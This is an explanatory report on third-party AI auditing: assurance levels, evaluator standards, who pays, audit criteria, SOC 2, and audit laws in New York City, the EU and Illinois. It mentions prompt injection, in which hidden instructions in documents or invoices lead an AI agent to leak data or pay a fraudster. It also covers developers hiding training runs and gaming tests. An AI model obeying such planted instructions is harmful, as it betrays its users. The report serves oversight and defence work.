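In its 2024 inspections, the PCAOB found that auditors had gathered too little evidence for their opinions in 39% of the audits it reviewed. The PCAOB deliberately picks many risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. But the auditors were experienced firms working under detailed rules, and they knew an inspector might reopen their files. Nobody publishes a comparable figure for AI audits.

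Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, a nonprofit that would set standards for auditors, inspect their work and revoke their credentials. It could test an audit's quality by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether the two reach the same conclusion. Governments would approve its standards, and several of them would share the power to appoint and remove its board, so that no single government could capture it. The board would also need members from outside the AI and auditing industries. Until a law creates such a body, Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent reviews of audit quality, although these reviews could only embarrass a careless auditor, not stop it from working.

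### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) would show readers how much an auditor saw and how much the auditor took on trust. In the table, each level includes the access of the levels listed above it.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor still assumes | What the audit should catch | When feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
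| AAL-1, limited | Outputs from several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; an organisation chart; written statements from the company | The company's statements are true | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | Some internal signals from key systems; samples of training and test logs; decision records; past incidents; staff from several departments | The samples are typical and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; policies that staff ignore | Early to mid-2026 |
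| AAL-3, high | The internals of all models; all training data; records of computing use; internal messages about safety | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs; the hardware itself; sites and staff at short notice | Nobody has a wholly new way to evade the checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Possibly late 2027 |

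Brundage and colleagues describe the access at AAL-1 as black-box, but the auditor also gets the probabilities behind each word and the model's written reasoning, which the term usually excludes. AAL-1 mainly lacks information about the company. Its sample conclusion is that a three-week evaluation found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. That conclusion doesn't cover any unreleased model that the company's own staff use.

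At AAL-2 the auditor reruns some of the company's tests and compares a statistical signature of the audited model with that of the model customers use, which would reveal whether the company had swapped models. The auditor also reads the company's safety cases, structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. Interviews can show whether staff make decisions the way the policy describes. A company hiding an entire project could still pass, because the auditor only samples what the company has disclosed.

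Auditors would close that gap at AAL-3 by accounting for the company's computing power. Training a large model takes many chips running for weeks or months, so if auditors can match nearly all of the chips' working time to known projects, little is left for a hidden one. AAL-4 would extend this to companies that tamper with the records or the hardware. Brundage and colleagues compare AAL-4 to the verification of arms-control treaties and suggest that the United States and China might one day need it to check compliance with an agreement on AI safety. They estimate that either level would cost several million dollars a year.

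Brundage and colleagues assumed that large investments would begin soon when they set the table's dates for AAL-3 and AAL-4, and they called both dates uncertain. The obstacles are institutional as well as technical. Their rules for AAL-3 require that someone other than the auditee pay the auditors and that an oversight body receive the unredacted reports. Even a developer willing to open every system to auditors would have no settled source of outside payment and no such body to receive the reports.

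Brundage and colleagues would start every frontier developer at AAL-1 and soon move the leading ones up to AAL-2. The level describes how confident the auditor is, so an AAL-3 audit could conclude with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor. The levels are preliminary sketches. They set no sample sizes, for instance, so two audit firms could both claim AAL-2 after doing very different amounts of work.

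If a company withholds access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to count the refusal against it. They describe this as established practice in other fields, including financial auditing. They also want each conclusion to name the model version and safety settings it rests on, and to lapse or drop a level when one of these materially changes. That would fix a weakness of annual certificates, but there is no agreed test for which changes are material. If every small update counted, no certificate would stay valid for long.

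### AEF-1, a checklist for evaluators

Eight organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025. They include METR, the think tank RAND and SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models for biological dangers. The forum's first standard, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*), is a voluntary checklist that evaluators can use to show that they had a baseline of access, independence and transparency.

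SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, has published how it applies the checklist. It asks for access to a version of the model close to the one customers will use, and to another without safety filters or safety training. If the access was inadequate, it reports that publicly. It accepts money from some companies to cover the cost of testing, but never on terms that depend on the result, and it discloses who paid.

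SecureBio chooses its own methods and writes its own conclusions. Developers see the report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information, but they cannot remove an unfavourable finding. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects the conclusions. It also goes beyond AEF-1 by keeping some test questions private. If a model scores much better on the questions SecureBio has shared than on the private ones, the developer may have trained the model on the shared questions.

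These conditions suit an evaluator who tests a model. They would not be enough for an auditor of the release rule because, as Bodkin and colleagues point out, AEF-1 does not require access to the development process, the source code or the people who built the system. Miles Brundage's institute, AVERI, belongs to the forum, and some of its staff helped write AEF-1. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage calls AEF-1 "a great start" but only a "bronze standard".

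*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) is much harsher about the rules on conflicts of interest. Bak-Coleman says that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that its rules require evaluators to disclose that a competitor owns part of them but don't expressly bar a competitor from controlling them. He imagines an evaluator who used to work for the developer and gave his shares to his sister, who still works there. Their father invested in the developer, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

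Few real cases would combine so many conflicts, but the job offer is realistic in a small field where developers and evaluators want the same experts. A longer list of required disclosures could cover it. Bak-Coleman's objection about future access is harder to address. An evaluator who hopes to test the next model has a reason to be lenient with this one, and a checklist for evaluators can't require the developer to invite a critic back.

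The AI Evaluator Forum has since gone further on ownership. Its *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators who work inside developers not to be owned or governed by any frontier AI company. This would exclude evaluators controlled by a rival developer. Evaluators should also have no other significant business with these companies. The letter is not binding.

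### Building a profession

Strict rules on competence and independence are hard to apply when there are few auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on evaluating frontier AI safety for specialised nonprofits and government institutes. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20.

The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts over 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market, which was worth about £1.01 billion in 2024. It projects that the market could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if barriers to AI adoption fall. But independent third-party firms make up a relatively small part of the market, and many of the other companies sell tools or advice, or check their own systems.

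In the roadmap, the government considered certifying individual professionals, certifying audit methods and accrediting whole firms. It favoured starting with the professionals because the field did not yet have settled methods for judging a firm. It planned to bring together experts to draft a voluntary code of ethics, a list of the skills auditors need and a description of the information they require from companies. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance techniques. That government left office in 2026, so the plan is not a reliable guide to current policy.

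Brundage and colleagues propose tiered credentials. Everyone seeking one would learn the basics of AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and specialists could add endorsements in fields such as biosecurity. People without a credential could still do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. Universities could supply many of these people, since researchers and graduate students already have many of the necessary skills.

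The definition of a qualified auditor also has legal consequences in Europe. Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice must obtain independent external evaluations unless they cannot find qualified evaluators. A strict definition would keep out weak evaluators, but it could also let more developers claim that they found no one qualified. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* reports on a workshop its AI Office held on these qualifications.

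Policymakers should decide which harms they want auditors to find before deciding who counts as qualified. Training more auditors will not help much if they learn to look for the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed assessment system could miss the most consequential mechanisms of risk, neglect the harms that most affect people, or protect AI companies more than the public. A credential focused on the risks of bioweapons and hacking, for instance, would not prepare an auditor to find bias in hiring software.

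### When the auditee pays

Most companies choose and pay their own auditors. Every standard in this section that addresses payment forbids a fee that depends on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the client. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) says that AI safety claims rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. This slightly exaggerates the problem, because government institutes such as AISI also test models, though usually with the developer's consent.

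The mildest remedies still let developers pay their auditors but limit conflicts of interest. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. They would also impose a waiting period on people moving between developers and auditors. These rules have drawbacks in a field where many experts have worked for a developer. Former employees may be unable to sell shares in a private company at short notice, and a long waiting period could exclude the people who best understand how a developer works. As a compromise, recent employees could serve as subcontractors on a narrow part of the audit.

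Another common rule limits how much of an auditor's income can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15% of annual fees. This rule fits frontier AI badly because there are so few developers. An auditor that worked only for frontier developers and earned equal fees from each would need at least ten clients to stay within a 10% limit. METR has counted only twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, so if each hired one auditor, only one such firm could meet the limit. Auditors could take other work as well, or regulators could set a higher limit, which Brundage and colleagues suggest may be necessary.

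Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies instead pay into a shared fund, with the first money coming through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. At $1 million per audit, the low end of the AAL-2 estimate, a yearly audit of all twelve companies would cost about $12 million, which they could easily afford. The harder problem is who controls the fund. If developers chose who received the money, an evaluator that offended one of them could lose work from all of them. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators as well as fund them, so keeping it free of industry control would matter even more.

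Insurers could also pay for audits. Brundage and colleagues think insurers would want accurate ones because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer's losses stop at the policy limit, so it has less reason to pay for a search for catastrophic risks. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to work best for ordinary risks from using AI systems. AVERI's donors include AIUC, which insures AI agents, although no single donor provides most of its money. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any one payment model because there is little evidence about which works.

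Some of the best evidence comes from an experiment with several hundred factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported by Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Normally each factory chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

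The researchers made all the changes together, so the payment alone may not explain the result. It is also much easier to remeasure smoke from a chimney than a model's ability to help with a cyberattack. Even so, the experiment suggests that AI auditors would report more honestly if the companies they audit neither chose nor paid them and if someone rechecked their work.

Changing who pays evaluators would still leave developers in control of access to their models. If an evaluator paid from a shared fund published a harsh report, the developer could refuse to let it test the next model. Preventing that would take a law or contract that gave the evaluator the right to test later models.

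## Why an audit needs criteria, and what auditors do without them

An auditor with a guaranteed fee and full access to a developer still needs criteria to judge the evidence against. Before taking on the work, auditors must check that the criteria have the five qualities the IAASB expects. If the criteria lack any of these, the auditor generally has to get the company to change them or turn the job down.

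Auditors can presume that criteria are suitable if they come from a law or from a recognised body that consulted openly, unless something suggests otherwise. They need to examine criteria more closely when a company wrote them for itself. AI developers write most of the criteria for how their models should behave, so their auditors can rarely presume that those criteria are suitable.

### Three claims about a chatbot

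Suppose a school wants to buy a chatbot for its pupils. The developer could make any of these claims:

- "Version 4 refuses at least 98% of the 2,000 harmful requests in a published test set."
- "Version 4 is adequately safe."
- "Version 4 caused no serious incidents last year." The developer counts an incident as serious only if a court has ruled that the chatbot caused an injury.

| Quality | What it means | Refuses 98% | Adequately safe | No serious incidents |
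|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Helps users of the report decide | Yes, if the test set resembles what pupils ask | Nobody can tell | Barely, because most cases take longer than a year to reach a ruling |
| Complete | Omits nothing that would affect their decision | For refusals only; it ignores bad advice given in answer to innocent questions | Nobody can tell | No, it omits complaints, near misses and lawsuits that the developer settled |
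| Reliable | Different auditors would get similar results | Yes, once the developer defines a refusal | No | Yes, they would all search the same court records |
| Neutral | Free from bias | Yes, if the developer did not choose the test set to suit its model | Nobody can tell | No, the definition excludes almost everything |
| Understandable | Users will read it the same way | Yes | No | Only if the report prints the definition |

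The first claim needs to be slightly more precise. For example, the developer should specify whether a reply that gives a warning and then answers the question counts as a refusal. An auditor could not assess the claim "adequately safe" at all, even for limited assurance.

The claim about incidents is the most likely to mislead the school because it is precise. An auditor could search court records, find nothing and truthfully report that the claim was correct, even if hundreds of parents had complained. Printing the definition in the report would help a careful reader, but the criterion would still be biased. The auditor should insist on a broader criterion, such as the number of complaints, user reports and lawsuits that allege harm to a child.

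### What goes wrong without agreed criteria

Now suppose the school's contract requires "an independent safety audit" and gives no further detail.

The developer and the auditor first have to agree on the scope. Danielle Supkis Cheek of Caseware, an audit-software company, calls this step "scope negotiation" in *A new frontier*, an article in the AICPA's Journal of Accountancy. The developer identifies the risks it is trying to prevent, which helps determine which criteria apply. The developer knows its product best, but it has a reason to leave out the weak parts. It might propose an audit of the text chatbot and omit the voice version that younger pupils use.

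The auditor then has to decide how much evidence is enough. If one conversation in 1,000 contains a harmful reply, a test of 200 conversations has an 82% chance of finding none. The auditor would need to test about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of finding at least one harmful reply. No rule requires the larger test, and it costs more.

Next, the auditor has to decide how large a fault must be to count as material. Financial auditors often start from about 5% of a company's pre-tax profit and adjust from there, but AI auditors have no such starting point. Suppose the auditor tests 20,000 conversations and finds 20 harmful replies, a rate of 0.1%. In a school where 1,000 pupils each have ten conversations a day, that rate would mean about ten harmful replies daily, but the developer might call it negligible.

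Without criteria, the auditor's liability is also hard to predict. A financial auditor sued by investors can try to show that the work met detailed professional standards. If the school sues an AI auditor after a pupil comes to harm, the court has little to rely on except expert witnesses, who already know about the harm when they judge the audit. This could hurt a careful auditor, but it could also protect a careless one, because the school would struggle to prove that 200 conversations were too few. Auditors may respond by choosing their words defensively. Supkis Cheek says her company calls its product an "evaluation report" because "assurance" is a regulated term in many places. That is a sensible precaution, but customers may not realise what the different name means.

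Finally, nobody can compare the reports. A rival developer's auditor might test 200 conversations, treat any rate below 1% as immaterial and issue a clean report. The first auditor, who tested 20,000 and treated a rate of 0.1% as material, might issue a critical one. The school could then buy the worse chatbot because that chatbot's auditor was less demanding.

### What auditors told researchers

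Auditors have described many of these problems. For *The emergence of artificial intelligence ethics auditing*, Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez interviewed 34 people at 23 organisations in seven countries between April and August 2022. Eighteen of the organisations audited other companies' AI, and five audited their own.

The most common complaint was about unclear rules and a lack of proven methods. Of 161 passages about challenges, 42 mentioned limited or uncertain regulation. One American auditor said that when clients asked for an expert opinion on what to do, the auditor had to answer, "I don't know, regulators don't know."

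Audits often had no fixed scope. They lasted from a few weeks to more than a year, and auditors and clients kept renegotiating what to cover, while outside auditors hoped for further work. Auditors ran statistical tests for bias and sometimes built fairer models themselves, but they let the client choose the threshold. An internal auditor in Canada had planned to define fairness, measure it and sort fair systems from unfair ones, but dropped the idea after reading more about the subject. Another auditor could not simply reuse the previous year's metrics because the field was changing so quickly.

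Many interviewees had no specific measure of an audit's success, and their reports went almost entirely to readers inside the client company. Many also said they might not be doing "true" auditing. Schiff and colleagues see this as a transitional stage in which auditors develop methods that a more independent profession can use later.

Better criteria would not have solved every problem, because some clients could not find their data or the people who had decided how to build a model. But this problem is connected to the lack of criteria. One interviewee said that companies did not budget for AI ethics because no well-defined regulation required it, and a company that doesn't expect an audit has less reason to keep the records an auditor would need.

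The study is better evidence of which problems exist than of how common they are. The researchers counted passages, so one interviewee could contribute several. They recruited interviewees partly through their own networks, and 34 of the 100 people they contacted took part. All 34 worked in the private sector.

A smaller study, *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (Sewandono, 2023), found similar problems at an established accountancy firm in the Netherlands. For this master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Sewandono interviewed AI auditors at the firm. Demand for their work was growing, mainly from clients who wanted to manage their reputation and their relations with stakeholders. The auditors assembled a list of questions for each client from several frameworks, but had difficulty combining the questions and deciding which were relevant.

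For a thesis, Sewandono merged fourteen AI auditing frameworks from the literature into one. To choose which of the merged framework's questions to ask, Sewandono borrowed a method from sustainability reporting, in which companies ask the people they affect which topics matter most. A mock audit of Public Eye, a system that monitors crowds in Amsterdam, started from the people being monitored, and the resulting questions concerned privacy, transparency and fairness. City officials might have cared more about whether the crowd counts were accurate. The method makes the choice of scope more open, but the scope still depends on whom the auditor asks. The thesis also covers only one firm, where Sewandono was an intern on the IT audit team.

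### What has changed since

Both studies predate most of the standards that AI auditors now use, and the 2022 interviews took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT. ISO/IEC 42001 has since given auditors criteria for a company's processes. Large accountancy firms also sell AI audits openly. CPA Practice Advisor's *KPMG Boosts AI Trust Services with New AI Assurance Offerings* lists services including testing a company's controls, checking a model's accuracy and providing formal assurance over AI systems.

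Criteria for how models behave have developed more slowly. The auditors whom Schiff and colleagues interviewed named the EU AI Act more often than any other regulation, and one said, "we're all waiting for regulation". Four years later, most of the Act's high-risk requirements still do not apply. The AICPA issued guidance on AI in October 2026, but Bacudo (2026), in *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*, reports that it concerns audits of financial statements. It covers how a client's use of AI could affect its accounts and how auditors use AI in their own work, so it would not help the school's auditor decide how many conversations to test.

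Some accountants avoid the problem by not offering a conclusion. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy* advertises agreed-upon procedures that the firm designs around each client's models. These can include checks for bias and drift (a gradual change in a model's inputs or performance). This is a reasonable service for a customer who knows which checks matter, but Sensiba promotes it under the heading "The Future of AI Trust Is Independent Assurance", even though a report on agreed-upon procedures gives no assurance.

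### SOC 2 and its missing AI criteria

Customers of American software companies often ask for a SOC 2 report, and many AI companies have one. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, the AICPA's family of reports on service providers. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial reporting. SOC 2 covers controls over the provider's systems and the data in them, and SOC 3 is a version of SOC 2 for general readers.

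Accountants base SOC 2 reports on the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and a company can add any of the other four depending on its services and its customers' needs, as the compliance consultancy Tevora explains.

| Category | What the company must achieve | Example at an AI company | AI failure that no criterion names |
|---|---|---|---|
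| Security | Keep out unauthorised users | Limits on who can copy the model's weights | Hidden instructions in a document cause the model to leak data |
| Availability | Keep the service running as promised | Backup servers | The service switches to a weaker model at busy times |
| Processing integrity | Process data completely, accurately and on time | A check that no uploaded file goes missing | The model invents a figure |
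| Confidentiality | Protect confidential business information | Deletion of customers' files on schedule | The model memorises one customer's file and repeats it to another |
| Privacy | Handle personal information as promised | Consent before training on users' chats | The model infers an illness from harmless details |

The criteria are broad enough that a good auditor could still examine any of the failures in the last column, but they don't specifically require it.

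This gap exists partly because the criteria date from 2017, and the AICPA last revised the accompanying "points of focus", which describe what controls might address, in 2022. It also exists because the AICPA wrote the criteria to suit any technology. They require a company to meet its own objectives, which it bases largely on its promises to customers. The same criterion can therefore apply to a new database and a new AI model, but the company decides what counts as a good enough model. The points of focus leave that decision with the company, because it need not address every one. Baker Tilly's *SOC 2 trust services criteria points of focus* explains that the company and its auditor determine whether the controls materially meet the criteria.

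Suppose two companies sell AI systems that read invoices and approve payments. Both must authorise, test and approve changes to their software. At the first company, two engineers try each model update on 20 invoices and approve it if the results look right. At the second, each update must correctly read at least 99% of 5,000 test invoices, some of which contain hidden instructions to pay a fraudster. Each company's auditor picks 25 updates, confirms that staff followed the company's procedure every time, and issues a clean report.

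Suppose each company then builds an update that misreads 6% of invoices. The engineers at the first company have a 29% chance of seeing no mistakes in their 20 invoices, while the second company's test will almost certainly block its update. Neither auditor did anything wrong, since each tested the controls the company had chosen.

A careful customer could discover the difference by reading a Type 2 SOC 2 report, which covers a period of time and lists the controls and the auditor's tests of them. But companies usually share these reports only under a confidentiality agreement, and the public version, SOC 3, leaves out the tests. SOC 2 auditors are not always competent, but even when both are, buyers who only check that a clean report exists will treat the two companies as equals.

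The AICPA is now revising the criteria. It opened a public consultation in late October (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026), and comments are due by 15 January 2027 (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria*, 2026). In November it also proposed changes to the criteria for how a company describes its system in the report (CPA Practice Advisor, *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria*, 2026).

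In *The future of SOC reporting*, a notice for a webcast about the coming changes, KPMG expected a restructured set of criteria designed only for SOC 2 and SOC 3, with new or enhanced considerations for AI. The effect of the AI considerations will depend largely on where the AICPA puts them. If AI appears only in the points of focus, the first invoice company could keep its 20-invoice test and its clean report. A requirement to describe how the company tests its models would be more useful, because customers could then see how little testing took place.

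### The joint AICPA and AIUC offering

The AICPA also took a quicker route in October 2026, when it joined with AIUC, the company behind the AIUC-1 standard for AI agents, to offer a new certification. The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026).

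AIUC-1 mainly adds direct testing of the agent. At the first invoice company, SOC 2 auditors would check who can change the system and how staff approve updates. Testers working to AIUC-1 could then give the agent an invoice with hidden instructions and see whether it paid the fraudster. This would make them much more likely to discover the company's weak testing.

The AICPA's involvement may persuade more customers to trust AIUC-1, but it does not remove AIUC's conflicts of interest, which include accrediting the auditors who use its own standard. Calling the standard "comprehensive" also overstates its scope. AIUC-1 has a principle on societal impact, but a review of business risk is mainly useful to the businesses that buy and sell the agent. People outside the contract, such as a supplier whose invoices the agent wrongly rejects, may need different criteria.

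### The case for relying on professional judgment

Many accountants think that existing standards already allow sound AI audits. In July 2025 the AICPA and CPA Canada published a joint paper on the role of accountants, and CPA Canada announced in *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) that audits led by accountants could address key AI risks. Standards such as ISAE 3000 cover almost any subject. Carrie Kostelec of the AICPA told the Journal of Accountancy that engagements share a rigorous process that addresses the relevant risks.

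Accounting Today's *Auditors find ways to examine AI despite lack of framework*, written before the EU passed its AI Act, describes how auditors examined AI without a framework. Jodie Lobana, a member of the International Internal Audit Standards Board, described a method that works for any technology. The auditor starts with the objectives of a process, identifies what could prevent them, determines which controls should exist and checks whether they work. Michael Hayes, an audit partner, does not understand actuarial tables but can audit them with an expert's help, and he expected to handle AI the same way. Ryan Hittner of Deloitte compared AI models to people, since auditors can't look inside an employee's head either and instead examine what the employee produces.

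Supporters of this view can also argue that detailed common criteria would make some audits worse, since no single pass mark suits every use. Richard Jackson of the accountancy firm EY contrasts an AI system that helps book a holiday with one that performs heart surgery. Auditors can instead start from the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and add what each system needs. Accountants have worked this way before, examining companies' sustainability and cybersecurity before the AICPA had written frameworks for either.

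This argument is strong when the report has one well-informed reader. A hospital that knows what accuracy it needs can write the criteria into its contract, and a competent auditor can check whether the system meets them. The argument is much weaker when many people rely on the report and none of them helped to set its terms. Jackson's example justifies different pass marks for holidays and surgery, but two systems that perform the same operation should have to meet the same pass mark. Also, if an auditor with good judgment refuses to accept a biased definition, the developer can hire a more accommodating auditor.

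In the same Accounting Today article, Amy Pawlicki, then an AICPA vice president, said accountants could probably examine AI using borrowed frameworks, but the results would vary between audits because none of the frameworks was authoritative. She believed there would be nothing to audit against until a suitable framework existed. ISO/IEC 42001 now gives auditors criteria for a company's processes, but they still largely lack criteria for how its models behave.

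### Criterion audits and standards boards

One remedy is to set the criteria separately, before the audit begins. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) proposes a "criterion audit" modelled on financial auditing. Someone first turns a general duty into specific criteria, and the auditor then checks the company's evidence against each one and reports a conclusion. The paper applies this approach to New York City's requirement for bias audits of hiring software.

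For the school's chatbot, "adequately safe" might become two criteria. The chatbot may give a harmful reply in at most one of every 10,000 test conversations written by child-safety specialists, and the developer must repeat the test before every update. An auditor could check both, and another auditor would probably reach the same answer.

The hard decisions would come earlier, when someone wrote the criteria. Choosing a threshold of one in 10,000 instead of one in 1,000 might determine whether most chatbots passed. If each auditor set the threshold separately for each client, the school still could not compare two reports.

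In *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim and colleagues (2024) call for a permanent body to develop and update auditing standards and methods. They argue that simply writing more standards can do harm, because inconsistent ones multiply and companies ignore them. Sewandono found fourteen frameworks, which auditors had trouble combining, and this supports the point about inconsistency. A permanent board could also respond when attackers found a new way around chatbots' safeguards, while a standard that takes years to revise would leave auditors testing for old attacks.

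Faster updates, however, leave less time for open consultation, which is one of the reasons auditors can presume that criteria are suitable. The comment period alone for the revised SOC 2 criteria lasts about eleven weeks. A board could consult fully on the parts that should rarely change, such as definitions, sample sizes and report formats, and update its test questions much faster. When it changed the questions, auditors could run the old and new versions on the same model so that readers could still compare results across years.

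The board would also have trouble staying neutral, since many of the people who know the latest models best work for the companies that build them. Accounting Today's *The profession that could fix AI governance hasn't been asked*, an opinion piece, already criticizes AI standards for emerging from collaboration with the institutions under assessment. Developers' staff could advise the board without voting on its decisions. The board would be well placed to judge whether a test measures harmful replies accurately, but how many of them a school should tolerate is for the school or lawmakers to decide. Developers could also keep choosing their own criteria unless a law or contract required them to use the board's.

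## Laws and pledges that order an audit without saying how

Governments have started to require AI audits before there are agreed criteria for them. Each requirement raises the same questions: what the auditor examines, which criteria apply, who may do the audit, what the auditor may see, and what the company must publish. Lawmakers have answered some of these in detail and left others to the companies and their auditors.

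Four measures commit companies to audits. New York City has required bias audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms and search engines. Illinois will require yearly audits of frontier developers from 2028. In September 2026, six AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors.

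| Measure | What the auditor examines | Criteria | Who may audit | Access | What the company publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144 | How often a hiring tool favours each sex and racial group | A formula with no pass mark | Anyone with no stake in the tool or the employer | No right to data | A summary of the results |
| DSA, Article 37 | Compliance with the Act's duties and any codes the platform has signed | The Act's own wording, much of it undefined | An independent organisation with proven expertise | Data, premises and answers to questions | The report, minus confidential details |
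| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the Act, including the developer's own safety framework | Mainly that framework | A third party with "demonstrated competence" and no shared financial interest | All materials "reasonably necessary" | A summary and a redacted report |
| White House Accord | Whether the company's controls work | Companies are to set minimum standards by 31 January 2027 | An "independent external auditor or evaluator", undefined | None announced | None announced |

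### New York City's hiring audits

Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts candidates for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each group by dividing the group's selection rate by the highest selection rate of any group.

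Suppose 500 men and 400 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 200 of the men and 120 of the women. The selection rates are 40% and 30%, so the impact ratio for women is 30/40, or 0.75. US regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination, but New York City's Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75, or even 0.2, and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

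If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. Suppose 270 of 500 men and 180 of 400 women do so. The rates are 54% and 45%, a fairly even ratio of 0.83. But if the employer interviews only the top 90 candidates, and 65 are men and 25 are women, the ratio is 0.48. The law does not require the auditor to calculate that second ratio. The audit also leaves out age and disability, and does not test whether high scorers do the job well.

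The employer largely decides whether it needs an audit. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, such as a recruiter's. An employer that treats the output as one factor among several can consider itself exempt.

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give candidates. Neither the researchers nor a job applicant could tell whether the remaining employers were breaking the law, used no such tool, or had judged theirs exempt.

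Groves and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 experts and practitioners involved in these audits. The auditors struggled to get data from employers and the vendors that build the tools. Interviewees disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor, since the law requires independence but no particular skill. Groves and colleagues concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing regime, partly because industry lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool so much that most companies thought theirs weren't covered.

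The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department also checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same 32.

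Better audit methods would not have fixed most of these problems. New York City told auditors exactly what to calculate, so two competent auditors with the same data should get the same ratio. But employers could exempt themselves, auditors had no right to the data, and the city rarely checked compliance.

### Yearly audits of large platforms in the EU

The DSA applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as YouTube, Facebook and TikTok. They must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, such as harm to children or elections, and take steps to reduce them. The Act covers the recommendation algorithms that choose what users see, though it is not specific to AI.

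Article 37 specifies much of what New York City's law leaves out. The platform must give auditors access to data and premises and answer their questions. An auditor cannot have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, accept a fee that depends on the result, or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to set out how it will respond. The platform must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it. Under a 2024 Commission regulation, the auditor must also provide reasonable assurance.

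The Act is much less specific about criteria. A platform must handle reports of illegal content in a "timely" and "diligent" manner, but the Act sets no deadline. The platform's measures against systemic risks must be "reasonable, proportionate and effective", and the Act does not define how much harm a measure must prevent to be effective.

In the first reports, which platforms published in late 2024, auditors filled many such gaps with their own benchmarks or the platforms'. EY, which audited Google's services, relied partly on Google's definitions of unclear terms and stated that its work was not a legal determination of compliance. It treated an error rate above 5% as material, though another audit firm could reasonably have chosen 1%. At a 5% threshold, a platform that handled 10 million reports of illegal content a year could mishandle up to 500,000 of them without the errors counting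 as material.

Writing the benchmark into the report at least lets readers dispute it. This approach works tolerably for a duty that produces countable records, such as handling complaints, but badly for systemic risk. An auditor can confirm that a platform assessed the risk to teenagers, held the meetings and approved new safeguards. The auditor would also need a measure of the harm to teenagers, and some idea of how much is too much, to judge whether the safeguards work.

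### Illinois SB 315

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits start a year later. The audit requirement covers companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

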